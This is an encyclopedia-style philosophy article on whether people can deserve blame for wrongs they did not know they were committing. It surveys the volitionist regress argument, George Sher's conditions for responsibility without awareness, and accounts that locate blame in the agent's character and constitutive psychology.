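# Responsibility for wrongs one did not know about: character-based and attributionist accounts

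## Ignorance as an excuse

In moral philosophy, the problem of responsibility for unwitting wrongdoing is whether, and why, a person can deserve blame for a wrong she did not know she was committing. Such wrongs are common, as when a mother forgets the family dog in a hot car, a driver misses a stop sign, or someone forgets a close friend's birthday. Other people tend to blame them, and they tend to blame themselves. Yet "I didn't know" is also a familiar excuse that people often accept.

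Some philosophers hold that people can be blameworthy for wrongs they did not know they were committing, and they look for the basis of that blame in the wrongdoer. George Sher bases it on the lapse's origin in the psychology that makes someone the person she is. Angela Smith and other attributionists base it on what the lapse shows about the person's judgments or her concern for others. Their main opponents hold that most of this blame is a mistake. The opponents' argument is short and its premises sound like common sense, so much of the debate consists of attempts to find the false premise.

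### Control and awareness

To be morally responsible for something, in the sense used here, is to be open to praise or blame for it. Causing something is not enough to make a person responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She may well not deserve blame for the explosion.

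Philosophers usually set two conditions on moral responsibility. The control condition, which concerns freedom, requires that the agent had enough control over what she did. A kleptomaniac who takes a candy bar does something wrong, but if her illness keeps her from controlling herself, indignation seems out of place. The epistemic condition covers whatever an agent must know, believe or be able to notice to be morally responsible for an act. Philosophers long treated it as straightforward and focused on free will. Around the turn of the century, several of them argued that the epistemic condition threatens ordinary blame whatever the truth about free will.

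Fernando Rudy-Hiller's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), uses a single case to explain what a person must be aware of to deserve blame. John presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. Rudy-Hiller gives four candidates for what John must be aware of: what he is doing, its wrongness (or the features that make it wrong), its likely consequences, and the fact that he could do something else instead. If John takes the button for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse, because he has no idea that he is starting a treadmill, that doing so is wrong, or that anyone may get hurt.

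Awareness in this sense requires less than knowledge. The philosopher Gideon Rosen imagines a man named Dorfman who poisons his wife's tea with arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic, though this time the arsenic is real. Dorfman had no good reason to trust the chemist, so his true belief that he is putting arsenic in the tea is not strictly knowledge, but nobody would think him less to blame. For this reason, many writers on the subject count a person as ignorant only if she lacks a true belief about the matter.

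John does not know the relevant facts, so his ignorance is factual. A morally ignorant person knows the facts but not that they make the act wrong. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, describes an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons' college education but not his daughters'. The father knows what he is doing, but he thinks it is fine because he grew up thinking so and everyone he takes seriously agrees. Rosen concludes that it would be unreasonable to blame him, though many philosophers disagree.

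Factual ignorance usually leads to some moral ignorance. John thinks he is turning on a light, so he doesn't realise that he ought not to press the button. He would realise this as soon as he learned about the treadmill, whereas the father isn't missing any relevant fact.

Rudy-Hiller adds a qualification in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. Suppose John would have pressed the button even if he had known that Mary was on the treadmill. Then he acted while ignorant but not because he was ignorant. The usual assumption is that ignorance can excuse an act only if it helps to explain the act, so John has no excuse.

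### Benighting acts

Ignorance does not always excuse. A man may be so drunk that he has no idea what he is doing, and people still hold him responsible for it if he got drunk freely. His responsibility is derivative, meaning that it comes from an earlier blameworthy act. Philosophers call the search for that earlier act "tracing". Responsibility is direct when it does not come from an earlier act.

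In 1983, Holly Smith (a different philosopher from Angela Smith) introduced the term "benighting act" for an act or omission that leaves the agent ignorant of the wrongness of what she does later. Suppose John works at the gym where the treadmill stands. Perhaps he threw away the operating booklet unopened when he started the job, never asked a colleague to show him around, or did not bother to read a conspicuous sign above the button warning that it starts the treadmill. Any of these could make his ignorance his own fault, and if so, he may deserve blame for what happened to Mary's arm after all.

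Not every failure to find out is a fault, though. Rosen gives a second example, Ed, who wanders onto private land while walking in the woods. If the owner posted clear signs and Ed was careless about looking for them, he is to blame for not knowing and so for trespassing, but if he kept a proper lookout and still missed them, he is not. Ed might have been able to check the boundaries at a local office first, but ordinary prudence does not require that of walkers. Rosen also supposes that someone has put a map of the property lines in Ed's backpack without telling him. Ed could then have found out just by opening the bag, but he is still not at fault, because he had no reason to look and so no duty to.

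Breaching a duty to know something does not by itself make a person blameworthy for not knowing it. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, describes a doctor who ought to have known about the side effect of a procedure, since a medical journal had described it in a supplement. She is not to blame for not knowing, because her nurse accidentally threw the supplement out before she saw it. Similarly, showing that John should have read the booklet does not show that he is blameworthy for not reading it, and the volitionists base their argument on this distinction.

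### The regress argument

Michael Zimmerman published the argument in 1997, and Rosen (2004) and Neil Levy (2011) published their own versions. Their position is volitionism, the view that all blame must rest on a choice the person knew was wrong.

They begin with the thought about Ed and John. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance has an excuse unless the ignorance is itself culpable, that is, unless she is to blame for it. Most people grant this much already. (There are a few dissenters, Holly Smith among them, who doubt that culpable ignorance always defeats the excuse.)

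The next premise is that a person can be culpable for ignorance only through something she did or failed to do earlier, because nobody can decide what to believe. John cannot choose to believe that the button starts a treadmill the way he can choose to press it. But he can choose whether to open the booklet, so any blame for his beliefs has to come from choices like that one.

James Montmarquet objects that people directly control their beliefs in controlling how carefully they form them, much as someone who whistles carefully controls both the care and the whistling. Zimmerman answers that whistling is an action and believing is a state. Care may produce a better belief, but that belief is a result of taking care and is no more under direct control than other results are. Zimmerman seems to have the stronger argument, but Montmarquet could give up direct control and still insist that a careless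 attitude is what people blame.

The regress starts with the premise that a benighting act is an act like any other, so an agent is culpable for it only if she meets the epistemic condition at the time. If John realised that he was doing something wrong when he threw the booklet away, the regress ends there. If not, he has an excuse for throwing it away unless that ignorance was itself culpable, which would require a still earlier benighting act. Perhaps he slept through the talk in which the manager told new staff to read the booklet. He would then be culpable for sleeping through it only if he knew that he ought to stay awake, or if his ignorance of that was culpable too.

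The search can go back a long way, but it can end in blame only if it reaches an act that the agent performed while fully aware that she should not. Philosophers call such an act akratic, meaning that it goes against the agent's own judgment of what to do. In Rosen's words, "the only possible locus of original responsibility is an akratic act." If no akratic act led to John's pressing the button, nobody can fairly blame him for Mary's broken arm.

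Under the strict version of the awareness requirement, an akratic agent must be consciously thinking that her act is wrong as she does it. Zimmerman argues that she is culpable only if her belief that the act is wrong plays a part in her reasons for acting, and that a belief she is not thinking of cannot play a part because she can neither follow nor defy it.

Rik Peels and others reply that background beliefs do play a part in people's reasons. Someone who decides to go to the park because she needs a break also believes that the park is pleasant and that her friends often go there, and she may go partly for those reasons without thinking about them. Similarly, a man absorbed in planning an attack can believe all along that the attack is wrong. It would also be odd if people could escape blame just by not thinking about whether what they are doing is wrong. These replies look strong, and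 Levy himself gave up the demand for conscious belief in a 2014 book. They support blame in some ordinary cases, perhaps including that of a babysitter who forgets about an infant's allergy, since she still has the knowledge. They don't support blaming John, who never had the belief at all.

### Who would go free

If the argument is sound, many ordinary judgments of blame are mistaken, and the volitionists accept this. Zimmerman and Levy think that people rarely perform benighting acts knowingly. For John's ignorance to count against him, he must have seen that he had a way of finding out, judged that he ought to take it, and declined. People seldom reason so explicitly. They forget to ask, or it never occurs to them that there is anything to ask.

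A true akratic does something while still judging that it is wrong. Much more often, a person judges that an act is wrong, wavers when the time comes, and talks himself into thinking it is reasonable, so that he is ignorant by the time he acts. The two cases look alike from the outside, and Rosen doubts that people can reliably distinguish them even in their own case.

Many more wrongdoers have an excuse if moral ignorance can excuse. In *Culpability and Ignorance*, Rosen (2003) argues that it can, just as factual ignorance can, and tentatively extends the excuse to ignorance about what one has most reason to do. An example from his 1999 notes shows how far that extension reaches. A woman he calls Bonnie elbows a parent with two children out of the way on a rainy afternoon and takes their cab. She knows that they have a right to it and that taking it is wrong, but she doesn't much care. Rosen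 nonetheless redescribes her as ignorant of the weight of moral reasons, because not caring amounts to thinking, mistakenly, that other people's rights and welfare count for little. She therefore has an excuse unless her ignorance is culpable. Rosen calls this redescription highly tendentious. If it holds, nearly everyone who does wrong without inner conflict acts from ignorance. Elizabeth Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate*, accordingly takes the main upshot of the argument to concern moral ignorance, although its conclusion is about akrasia.

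FitzPatrick thinks the weakest step in the skeptical argument is the doubt about whether we can identify akratic acts. He reports eating a large bowl of Belgian chocolate ice cream while knowing that he shouldn't, given his cholesterol and the two helpings he had already had that week. People often feel guilt or shame while they are acting, which is good evidence that they have not persuaded themselves that the act is fine. Sometimes they admit afterwards that they knew better. This seems right, and it refutes the claim that blame is never justified.

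A narrower argument remains, however, which FitzPatrick considers the deeper one. He takes Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, and supposes that Potter regards his business practices as merely aggressive, having learned from an equally ruthless father that searching reflection was for sissies and philosophers. At each stage of his life, Potter is already acting on a skewed view of things, so there may have been no moment when he knew that he ought to think harder and refused. The problem is then more than the difficulty of detecting a knowing wrong, since there may be none. FitzPatrick's own answer is that vices such as arrogance and laziness can make ignorance culpable without any knowing wrong, provided that the person could reasonably have done better.

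### The four theses and who rejects them

Most philosophers take a result like this as a sign that a premise has gone wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry breaks the argument into four theses:

1. Derivative blameworthiness for actions: someone who does wrong out of ignorance is blameworthy only if, and because, she is culpable for the ignorance.
2. Derivative blameworthiness for ignorance: ignorance is culpable only if it comes from a benighting act that the agent performed in full awareness.
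3. Awareness: for ordinary acts and benighting acts alike, the agent must consciously believe that the act is wrong overall, and it does not suffice that she knows of the features that make it wrong.
4. Parity: the two theses about derivative blameworthiness hold for every kind of ignorance, moral as well as factual.

Sher rejects the thesis of awareness and the thesis of derivative blameworthiness for actions, because he thinks a person can be directly blameworthy for a wrong she was unaware of, so long as she should and could have been aware of it. Angela Smith rejects both theses of derivative blameworthiness even where the ignorance is factual, since forgetting a friend's birthday can by itself reveal too little concern for the friend. Quality-of-will theorists judge people by how much regard their acts express for others' morally important interests. They start by rejecting the thesis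 of awareness and end up rejecting all four theses.

Smith differs from most quality-of-will theorists over cases like John's. Most of them require that the agent know the plain facts of what she is doing. They would blame the father of 1952, who knew how he was treating his daughters, but they would excuse John, as volitionists would, unless his ignorance was itself his fault.

### Lapses with no earlier fault

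It would be simpler to keep the four theses and defend ordinary blame by tracing it to earlier choices. Perhaps most people who forget or fail to notice something important did cut a corner earlier. Sometimes this is clear, as with FitzPatrick's doctor, who orders a transfusion of the wrong blood type because she did not double-check the patient's chart. If she knew she was forgetful, she should have arranged for someone to back her up. She may well have known that she should and not done it, out of embarrassment or to save trouble, hoping that nothing would go wrong. She would then be to blame for the transfusion because she knowingly took that risk.

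But suppose she had never slipped in this way before, and checking did not occur to her. Doctors are normally entitled to rely on their memory for this sort of thing, so she broke no duty by having no safeguard against its failure. Rosen, whose case it is, treats her as not knowing at that moment that she should be checking this particular chart. Nothing earlier in her life makes this ignorance her fault.

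The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* gives an example that builds on one of Randolph Clarke's. Frank burns down a rented house because he forgot to turn off the stove. He has never forgotten it before, and it has never crossed his mind that he should take more care. Many people still think that the landlord may blame him. If they are right, Frank can be blameworthy without having committed an earlier fault.

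In Sher's best-known example, Alessandra drives to her children's school to collect them on a very hot day and leaves the dog in the van because the errand has never taken long. At the school, misbehaviour and administrative bungling take hours to sort out, and she forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. It is hard to say when she could have gone wrong earlier. Leaving a dog for a couple of minutes does not seem wrong, and she could not have predicted the trouble at the school, so she had no duty to set an alarm on her phone.

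Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless disagree. They think such cases usually do contain an earlier failure to guard against forgetting, and that an agent can be responsible for what follows if she was aware of running that risk, even if she never consciously decided to do wrong. This improves on the strict volitionist version of tracing and probably covers many lapses. Someone who leaves a dog in a hot car every week may well have thought that she could one day forget the dog. But their account works only if the person had some inkling of the risk, and Frank had none. If he should have been on guard anyway, then everyone who cooks without a timer is at fault each time, and that fault is too slight and too common to explain the particular anger people feel at the one whose house burns down.

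Another way to save tracing is to look for the fault in how the person formed their character. Manuel Vargas raised a difficulty for this with the case of Jeff, who as a schoolboy sets out to become a jerk because jerks seem to do well with girls. He succeeds, and years later lays off his employees with no thought for their feelings. People blame him for that, but Vargas doubts that a schoolboy could have foreseen it. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini answer that the boy only needed to be able to foresee that being a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly at some point. This answer is fairly convincing for Jeff, since he chose to become a jerk.

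Lapses seldom have such a history. Examples are a ferry pilot daydreaming and steering too near the rocks, a soldier falling asleep on guard, and a driver merging carelessly onto a busy highway. Even when a defect of character causes such a lapse, it is hard to find a time when the person knew she ought to correct it and chose not to. Alessandra may not even have a defect to correct, since she was distracted by concern for her children. Anyone who still blames her needs a reason that does not depend on what she did before she forgot the dog.

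## Sher's condition: what an agent should have noticed

George Sher thinks that Alessandra is blameworthy for forgetting, whatever she did or failed to do beforehand. He argues for this in *Who Knew? Responsibility Without Awareness* (2009), the first book on the epistemic condition. Before giving his own account, he criticizes what he calls the searchlight view, an assumption he thinks many philosophers share.

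### The searchlight view

On the searchlight view, people are responsible only for the features and consequences of their acts that they are aware of. The name compares consciousness to a beam of light, which can be too narrow or too dim to reach everything about an act. People need not be dwelling on a feature to be responsible for it, since passive awareness counts too, as the criminal law theorist Kimberly Ferzan explains in her review of the book for Jotwell.

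Sher finds the searchlight view in Henry Sidgwick, Jean-Paul Sartre, Barbara Herman and Michael Zimmerman, whose regress argument relies on a strict version of it. He objects that the view conflicts with firmly held judgments about particular cases and has no good independent defence. He needs both objections because, as Neal Tognazzini points out in a review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the cases alone show only that if the searchlight view is true, many ordinary judgments of blame are badly wrong. Volitionists accept that conditional and give up the judgments.

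### Four of the nine cases

Sher describes nine people whom the searchlight view would excuse but whom, he thinks, nearly everyone would blame. Alessandra is the best known. She left the family's border collie in the van, forgot about the dog during several indignant hours at her children's school, and returned to find it unconscious.

Alessandra does not know that she is doing wrong, or even that she is leaving anything undone, and she has nothing against the dog. Sher uses the case to show that people blame someone for forgetting even when they did so without ill will and the blame cannot be traced to an earlier fault.

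Wren is on guard duty in a combat zone. Twice she catches herself dozing and shakes herself awake, but then she falls into a deep sleep and leaves the compound unguarded. People blame sentries who sleep, even though a sleeping person is unaware of what she is doing. Sher denies that Wren's lapse can be traced to an earlier choice, but hers is his weakest case for that claim. She had two warnings, and she could perhaps have walked about or asked someone to relieve her. If she saw that and stayed where she was, she knowingly ran a risk, and tracing her lapse to that choice explains her blame quite well. Sher must therefore assume she thought that shaking herself awake had worked.

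Father Poteet, a good driver, is gathering speed to join a busy freeway from a very short merge lane. He must either pull in front of an eighteen-wheeler or stop abruptly, and he decides in a split second, wrongly, that he has room. The truck jackknifes across four lanes and many people suffer serious injuries. Poteet's failure is one of judgment, since he knows that he is merging but not that the gap is too small. His only apparent earlier choice, to drive there, was innocent. Sher has written that people would definitely blame Poteet. That seems too confident, since many would call it a terrible mistake and might not have thought about it at all had the truck stopped in time. *The Significance of Unintentional Omission* (Benchimol 2012) notes that Sher himself, in an earlier paper, was unsure whether the way Poteet processes visual cues belongs to his character.

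Sher gives the example of Sylvain, a college professor with too much empathy. He identifies so readily with troubled students that he grants their requests for extra credit, and he often forgets that less aggressive students would welcome the same chance. His grading is therefore inconsistent and unfair. Sher uses him to show that people also blame others for lacking moral insight. Sylvain never saw the unfairness and ignored it, because each student who comes to his office absorbs him in the same way.

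Benchimol adds an argument that applies even when the lapse can be traced to an earlier choice. He imagines Mikael, who remembers the day before his anniversary that he should book a table for dinner. Mikael is driving in heavy traffic, so he sensibly decides to phone from home. Then he becomes absorbed in a story on the radio and forgets the anniversary. His partner is furious, but Mikael's decision to wait was the right one, so he cannot be to blame for making it.

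Benchimol thinks that tracing gets the object of the anger wrong even when the earlier choice was a bad one. Mikael's partner minds that he forgot, and she would want him to set reminders only because she wants him to remember. Alessandra's children would be upset about Sheba, and it would hardly comfort them to learn that their mother had no reason to set an alarm. This is a good account of what people are angry about, but it will not persuade a volitionist, who already thinks that much of the anger is mistaken.

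It is also unclear what people mean when they judge Sher's agents responsible. Another of these agents, Julian, daydreams about his girlfriend while piloting a ferry and runs it into submerged rocks. Tognazzini agrees that Julian is responsible but isn't sure what he is agreeing to. He may be thinking that Julian should lose his credentials, or that the accident should change how his friends see him, or only that Julian, and nobody else, was at the helm. Each of these might require a different degree of awareness on Julian's part. This worry seems right, and it makes the cases weaker evidence than Sher takes them to be, because people can judge an agent responsible without thinking that he deserves resentment.

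### Two defences of the view

Sher's other complaint is that the searchlight view has nothing to recommend it apart from its familiarity. He considers two defences.

One argument starts from the purpose of the concept of responsibility. On a view that Sher associates with Christine Korsgaard and Hilary Bok, responsibility is fundamentally a practical notion, which belongs to the standpoint of someone deciding what to do. A person deciding what to do can take into account only what she is aware of. While Alessandra was arguing with the school, she could not take the heat in the van into account. If responsibility belongs to that standpoint, it seems to cover only what the agent is aware of.

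Sher replies that this confuses two perspectives. People occupy the engaged perspective when they act and the detached perspective when they consider other people's acts. While acting, people can go on only what they are aware of. But those who judge Alessandra can see the hot van and the hours passing, and they have no reason to consider only what was on her mind. Alessandra can take the same perspective on herself afterwards. Sher's reply succeeds against this defence, because a fact that could not guide her deliberation may still bear on how others should assess her.

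The other defence is that it seems unfair to hold someone responsible for what she could not control, and she apparently cannot control what she is unaware of. Sher thinks this argument rests on the same confusion. He adds that people constantly respond to demands they are not conscious of. They follow rules of logic without thinking about them, an honest person doesn't consider lying, and a kind one often acts kindly by reflex. So a demand can apply to a person's whole cognitive and motivational system, including the parts outside her consciousness.

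The distinction between perspectives helps less here, because whether it is fair to blame Alessandra is already a question for the people judging her, and they may decide that her awareness matters. Neil Levy gives them a reason to, as Lacey (2016) explains in *Responsibility without Consciousness*. Levy draws on cognitive psychology to argue that consciousness integrates information from brain systems that otherwise work separately, and that only this integration makes a person fully responsive to reasons. If Levy is right, people judging from the outside can also see the difference between aware and unaware agents. Sher's examples of reflexive honesty and kindness also show only cases where unconscious guidance works, and in Alessandra's case it failed.

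Much of the searchlight view's appeal may come from the weaker claim that awareness makes a wrongdoer more blameworthy. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, observe that someone who knows she is about to harm another person without justification seems more blameworthy than someone who does the same harm unaware. They conclude that consciousness is relevant to responsibility but not necessary for it. On that view, a woman who deliberately left her dog to suffer would be far more blameworthy than Alessandra, who could still be somewhat to blame.

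### The full condition

Sher thinks that the searchlight view cannot be repaired just by adding that people are also responsible for what they should have been aware of. Alessandra violated one requirement by leaving the dog in the heat. If she should have remembered the dog, she violated a second requirement, also without realising it. Adding the second requirement does not explain how anyone could be responsible for violating a requirement she was unaware of.

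Someone who knowingly does wrong takes the wrongness into account in choosing, which makes the wrong her own. An unwitting wrongdoer lacks this connection to her wrong, so Sher connects her to it through her constitutive psychology, the states that sustain her normal patterns of conscious thought and deliberation.

His final condition assumes that the agent acts voluntarily and meets any other requirements that have nothing to do with what she knows. She is then responsible for a morally or prudentially relevant feature of her act if, and only if, one of the following is true:

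1. She is consciously aware, when she acts, that the act has that feature (that it is wrong, foolish, right or prudent).
2. She is unaware that the act is wrong or foolish although she has evidence that it is, and her failure to recognise this (a) falls below some applicable standard and (b) results from the interaction of some combination of her constitutive attitudes, dispositions and traits.
3. She is unaware that the act is right or prudent, but she has had enough cognitive contact with the evidence for its rightness or prudence to be able to act on that basis.

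Sher admits that his condition is "complicated and unlovely". The clause about conscious awareness keeps what the searchlight view required, but makes it only one of several routes to responsibility. The clause about right and prudent acts covers Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps the runaway slave Jim while believing that he is doing wrong. Huck deserves credit because he responds to the reasons for helping, even though he doesn't recognise them as reasons.

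The clause about unnoticed wrongs has to explain why Alessandra is responsible. She has the evidence, because she put Sheba in the van herself and knew how hot it was. The clause also applies directly to John, who pressed the treadmill button. If the button had no label and nobody had told him what it did, he had no evidence and is not responsible. If he failed to take in a conspicuous sign, he is responsible, provided that the failure was substandard and came from his constitutive psychology. This judgment does not depend on whether he once knew that he ought to read signs, so no regress starts.

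The requirement of evidence also limits whom Sher's condition holds responsible. He imagines a babysitter, Scout, who calms a colicky baby with fruit juice and vodka because she doesn't know that alcohol is bad for babies. The baby ends up in hospital with alcohol poisoning. Sher thinks people blame Scout, and surely they do. But his condition holds her responsible only if she had at some time learned enough about alcohol and babies to infer that alcohol is bad for them. If she never had, the condition implies that she is not responsible, however astonishing her ignorance is.

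Sher's condition also covers foolish acts. Suppose a hiker sets out on a hot day without water because she forgot to pack it. Nobody else suffers, but she had the forecast, she should have thought of the water, and something in her own psychology led her to forget it. Sher's condition then makes her responsible for the foolishness, just as Alessandra is responsible for the wrong. This is plausible, since people do say that such a hiker has only herself to blame. But nobody resents her. If she can meet the condition without resentment being appropriate, the condition cannot fully explain why resentment is appropriate when a dog collapses. Sher would presumably say that the wrongness of the act explains the rest.

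### Where the standard comes from

Sher derives the standard for what an agent should have noticed from morality, because he wants it to have more authority than a claim about what most people would have noticed. He holds that moral demands "address us precisely in our capacity as reason-responders". On his view, a person should have recognised a consideration if she could have done so and had to in order to do her duty.

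Alessandra had a duty not to let Sheba suffer in the heat, and she could not fulfil it without remembering that Sheba was in the van. So she should have remembered, assuming that she could. No duty of hers depended on noticing that the school had repainted its corridor, so she did nothing substandard if she missed it. Because the requirement to notice comes from the duty, its force does too.

This requirement differs from the duties of inquiry in Rosen's examples. Ed, the walker in the woods, had a duty to do something, which was to look out for signs. Sher's account instead requires Alessandra to be in a particular mental state, that of having the dog in mind. Someone can meet every duty of inquiry and still fail to have in mind what she should.

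The standard also has to take some account of the particular person. Criminal lawyers have long argued about how much of a defendant's character to include in the "reasonable person" they compare her with. According to Ferzan, Sher would include none of it, because the traits that make someone who she is belong to her and not to her situation. In another of his examples, Joliet hears noises downstairs, panics and shoots her son, taking him for a burglar. Her tendency to panic does not lower the standard for her. If it did, every failing would excuse the wrongs it led to.

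Sher also requires ability. Morality cannot require what a person is unable to do, so it cannot require a blind man to see a warning sign, and someone whose paranoia has destroyed her capacity to weigh evidence may also be exempt. This requirement is sensible, but Sher must then distinguish a tendency to panic, which is no excuse, from an inability to stay calm, which is. The two can look much the same in someone who has just heard a noise downstairs.

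### Whether Alessandra could have remembered

Sher holds that saying someone could have remembered something means only that she would have remembered it "in an appropriate range of alternative situations". In these situations her circumstances are somewhat different, but she is as she was at the time. He does not rely on her past record of remembering, because she may have lost the ability since.

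Levy objects that the test is either too demanding or too easy to meet, depending on the range of situations considered. If the range includes only afternoons like the actual one, with the same hours of argument and the same worry about the children, Alessandra would probably remember the dog on very few of them. She therefore lacked the ability to remember, so morality could not require it of her and she has an excuse. But if it is enough for her to remember in a single possible situation, then nearly everyone could have noticed nearly everything, and many people who seem blameless turn out to be blameworthy.

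A range in between, such as all her trips to the school, would avoid both results. She remembers Sheba on nearly all of those trips, but on most of them nothing competes for her attention, so they are weak evidence of what she could do on this one.

Sher may have a reply. Tognazzini reports that he explains "could have" partly by the physical mechanisms at work in the agent and partly by alternative situations. So one might hold Alessandra's memory fixed and vary the prompts. Suppose a child had mentioned Sheba, or Alessandra had glanced out at the car park, or someone had complained about the heat. If any of these would have sent her running to the van, her memory was working, unlike that of someone with amnesia, who would not have responded. But there were no such prompts that afternoon, and people who blame Alessandra think she should have remembered without them.

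Philosophers usually describe the trouble at the school as putting Alessandra under strain, but not enough to excuse her. This description assumes an answer to the question that the range of situations was supposed to settle, which is whether the strain excuses her. It is hard to see how to choose the range without first deciding how much distraction a decent dog owner should be able to withstand. Someone who thinks that three hours of indignation is no excuse will choose a range in which she usually remembers, and someone more forgiving will choose a different one.

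This does not refute Sher, and his opponents have a similar problem. Levy requires only that the relevant facts be readily available to the agent, whether or not she is thinking of them. Lacey tests this requirement on journalists who paid prison officials for information without knowing that doing so was an offence. She argues that, to decide whether that fact was available to them, people would end up asking what a journalist can reasonably be expected to find out. That question is about standards, and studying the journalists' minds would not answer it. Still, Sher presents ability as a limit on what morality can require. If people must consult their moral expectations to decide who had the ability, it cannot limit those expectations as firmly as he suggests.

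### Becoming aware as something that happens

Some critics would object even if the range were clear. Ferzan admires Sher's book but still opposes punishing people for negligence. She argues that people who fail to notice a risk can do nothing about the failure at that moment, because their minds are not on the risk. They could have controlled it only indirectly, by doing something earlier to help themselves remember. Ferzan also thinks that forgetting and misjudging risks are so common, and have so many different causes, that they show no moral defect.

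Sher concedes that we do not control what we become aware of, writing that "becoming aware is not something we do but something that happens to us". In her 2011 review of the book, Dana Nelkin objected that if Alessandra's failure to remember was not under her control, it is unclear how it could help to make her directly responsible for what happened to the dog. Saying she should have remembered sounds like saying she should have done something, and on Sher's own account there was nothing of that kind for her to do.

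In earlier papers, Sher argued that agents like Alessandra have partial control over their acts because their own characters determine them. Simkulet (2014), in *In Control*, replies that being determined by one's character is not control, but thinks that the agents in all nine cases nevertheless had a morally relevant kind of control. The cases therefore do not threaten the principle that responsibility requires control. By the time of *Who Knew?*, as Benchimol explains, Sher had accepted that control involves awareness of what one is doing, so he replaced the control requirement with origination. On this view, a wrong is the agent's own if her constitutive psychology caused it in the right way, and conscious choice is only one way for that to happen.

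If control doesn't matter, it is not obvious why it should matter whether Alessandra could have remembered. Sher can answer that her ability helps determine whether she was required to remember, since morality does not require the impossible. Requirements that concern states of mind are also familiar, since people think that a friend ought to be glad at good news, though nobody can be glad at will. Randolph Clarke, who keeps the requirement of control, is more cautious. On his view, the standard implies no obligation to notice and only makes a failure to notice count as faulty.

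Neither answer settles Ferzan's other question, which is what people are blaming when they blame Alessandra. It might be her character, her act or her constitutive make-up, and Ferzan finds the causal story too mechanical to decide between them. Sher replies that they are blaming Alessandra herself, since the forgetting came from her. But Sheba's collapse also came from the weather and the school's bungling, and nobody resents those. So Sher has to explain which causes inside a person count as the person, and why she should deserve blame for what they produce.

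## Constitutive psychology: which states are the agent's own

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argues that a cause inside a person counts as the person only if it is a lasting part of her character. He calls actions "temporary and perishing" and holds that she is not responsible for an action that comes from nothing lasting in her, even if it breaks every rule of morality. For Hume, a bad act matters as evidence of a bad passion or principle in the person, which is what people condemn.

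Hume thinks this explains several ordinary habits of blame. We blame people less for hasty acts than for planned ones, because a hasty temper shows itself only now and then and doesn't affect the whole character. Sincere repentance removes the blame for a crime, because the act is no longer evidence of the reformed person's character. And "Men are not blamed for such evil actions as they perform ignorantly and casually", because the causes of those actions are momentary. If he is right, Alessandra is not to blame for forgetting her dog in the van, unless she forgot because of some lasting trait such as callousness towards animals.

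Sher can therefore use only part of Hume's view. He agrees that conduct must come from the agent's character before anyone can hold it against her. But he needs a different account of character, on which Alessandra is blameworthy but not callous.

### Good people who act badly

In *In Praise of Blame* (2006), Sher gives two reasons for not fully accepting Hume's view. One is that people can deserve blame for acting out of character, as when an honest person lies, a brave soldier runs away, or a kind person lashes out. Sher reads Hume as committed to excusing all three. Excusing them does seem wrong, since the victim of a lie has a complaint even if the speaker never told another.

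His other reason is that blaming someone for an act need not imply that she is a bad person. Sher's example is Celeste, who is warm and generous but prone to enthusiasms, most recently for the transforming power of searing honesty. When she meets someone who is unattractive and self-conscious about it, she is strongly inclined to steer the conversation to a safer topic. She resists and instead gives a speech on the need to face up to the misfortune of ugliness. Halfway through, her kindness reasserts itself, but she is too tense to find the words to undo the damage.

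Sher thinks Celeste is a very good person who is nevertheless to blame for what she said. In his view, how much blame she deserves depends only on how badly she behaved. He also wants to avoid an awkward consequence of Hume's position. If the real target of blame is bad character, people would be just as justified in condemning someone with the same character who never gets a chance to act on it.

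Benchimol replies that Celeste is good overall but not wholly good. Her remarks show an obsession with honesty and too little regard for the other person's feelings, and these are bad features even in a good person. He thinks blame always points to some such feature. This reading of Celeste is convincing, since she felt inclined to be kind and overrode it. It is harder to find a bad feature in Alessandra.

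Benchimol also denies that only the badness of the act counts. He imagines a doctor who, after a disaster, can save either one patient or two others. The doctor rightly saves the two, but he does so because he hopes to steal the diamonds in the pockets of the patient he lets die. He seems blameworthy although letting her die was not wrong. Sher accepts that people can deserve blame for their traits as well as their acts, so he could reply that people blame the doctor for his greed. That reply seems adequate, but it brings back Hume's idea that a person's motives can themselves be the target of blame.

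### The states that sustain a person's thinking

To avoid Hume's conclusions, Sher needs an idea of character that does not consist of virtues and vices or amount to a verdict on the whole person. This is his notion of constitutive psychology, which he defines in several ways, some broader than others.

*In Praise of Blame* defines an act as blameworthy when it comes from the interplay of the many wants, convictions and small-scale tendencies that make someone "the person he is". This ties the relevant states to the person's identity but does not say how to pick them out. *Who Knew?* is more specific. According to Ferzan's review in Jotwell, Sher identifies the agent "not only with his subjectivity or rationality but also with their causes". His account starts from the fact that only someone who can think consciously and respond to reasons can be responsible for anything, which tempts philosophers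 to identify the responsible agent with her consciousness or reason alone.

Sher points out that people's decisions depend on their background beliefs, their moral commitments, what they happen to notice, how optimistic they are and how they feel about risk. Since he also includes physical states, the list can extend to things few people would mention in describing themselves, such as which ideas call up which others, how quickly they draw inferences, and the neural mechanisms behind both.

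The list of states that make up the agent needs a limit. On one of Sher's definitions, the agent consists of the physical and psychological states that interact to "sustain his characteristic patterns of conscious and rational activity". Taken literally, this could include the heart, which keeps a person thinking. Elsewhere he limits the agent to whatever determines the contents of her conscious thoughts and deliberations, which excludes the heart because it does not determine what she thinks about. A thyroid disorder is harder to place, since it can change a person's mood and so change what occurs to her.

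The word "characteristic" also excludes some causes. Benchimol takes it to mean that a constitutive state must contribute regularly to how a person thinks. If someone who is usually polite snaps at a colleague under extreme pressure, the cause may be a state that hardly ever operates in her. Sher could then attribute the rudeness to her situation.

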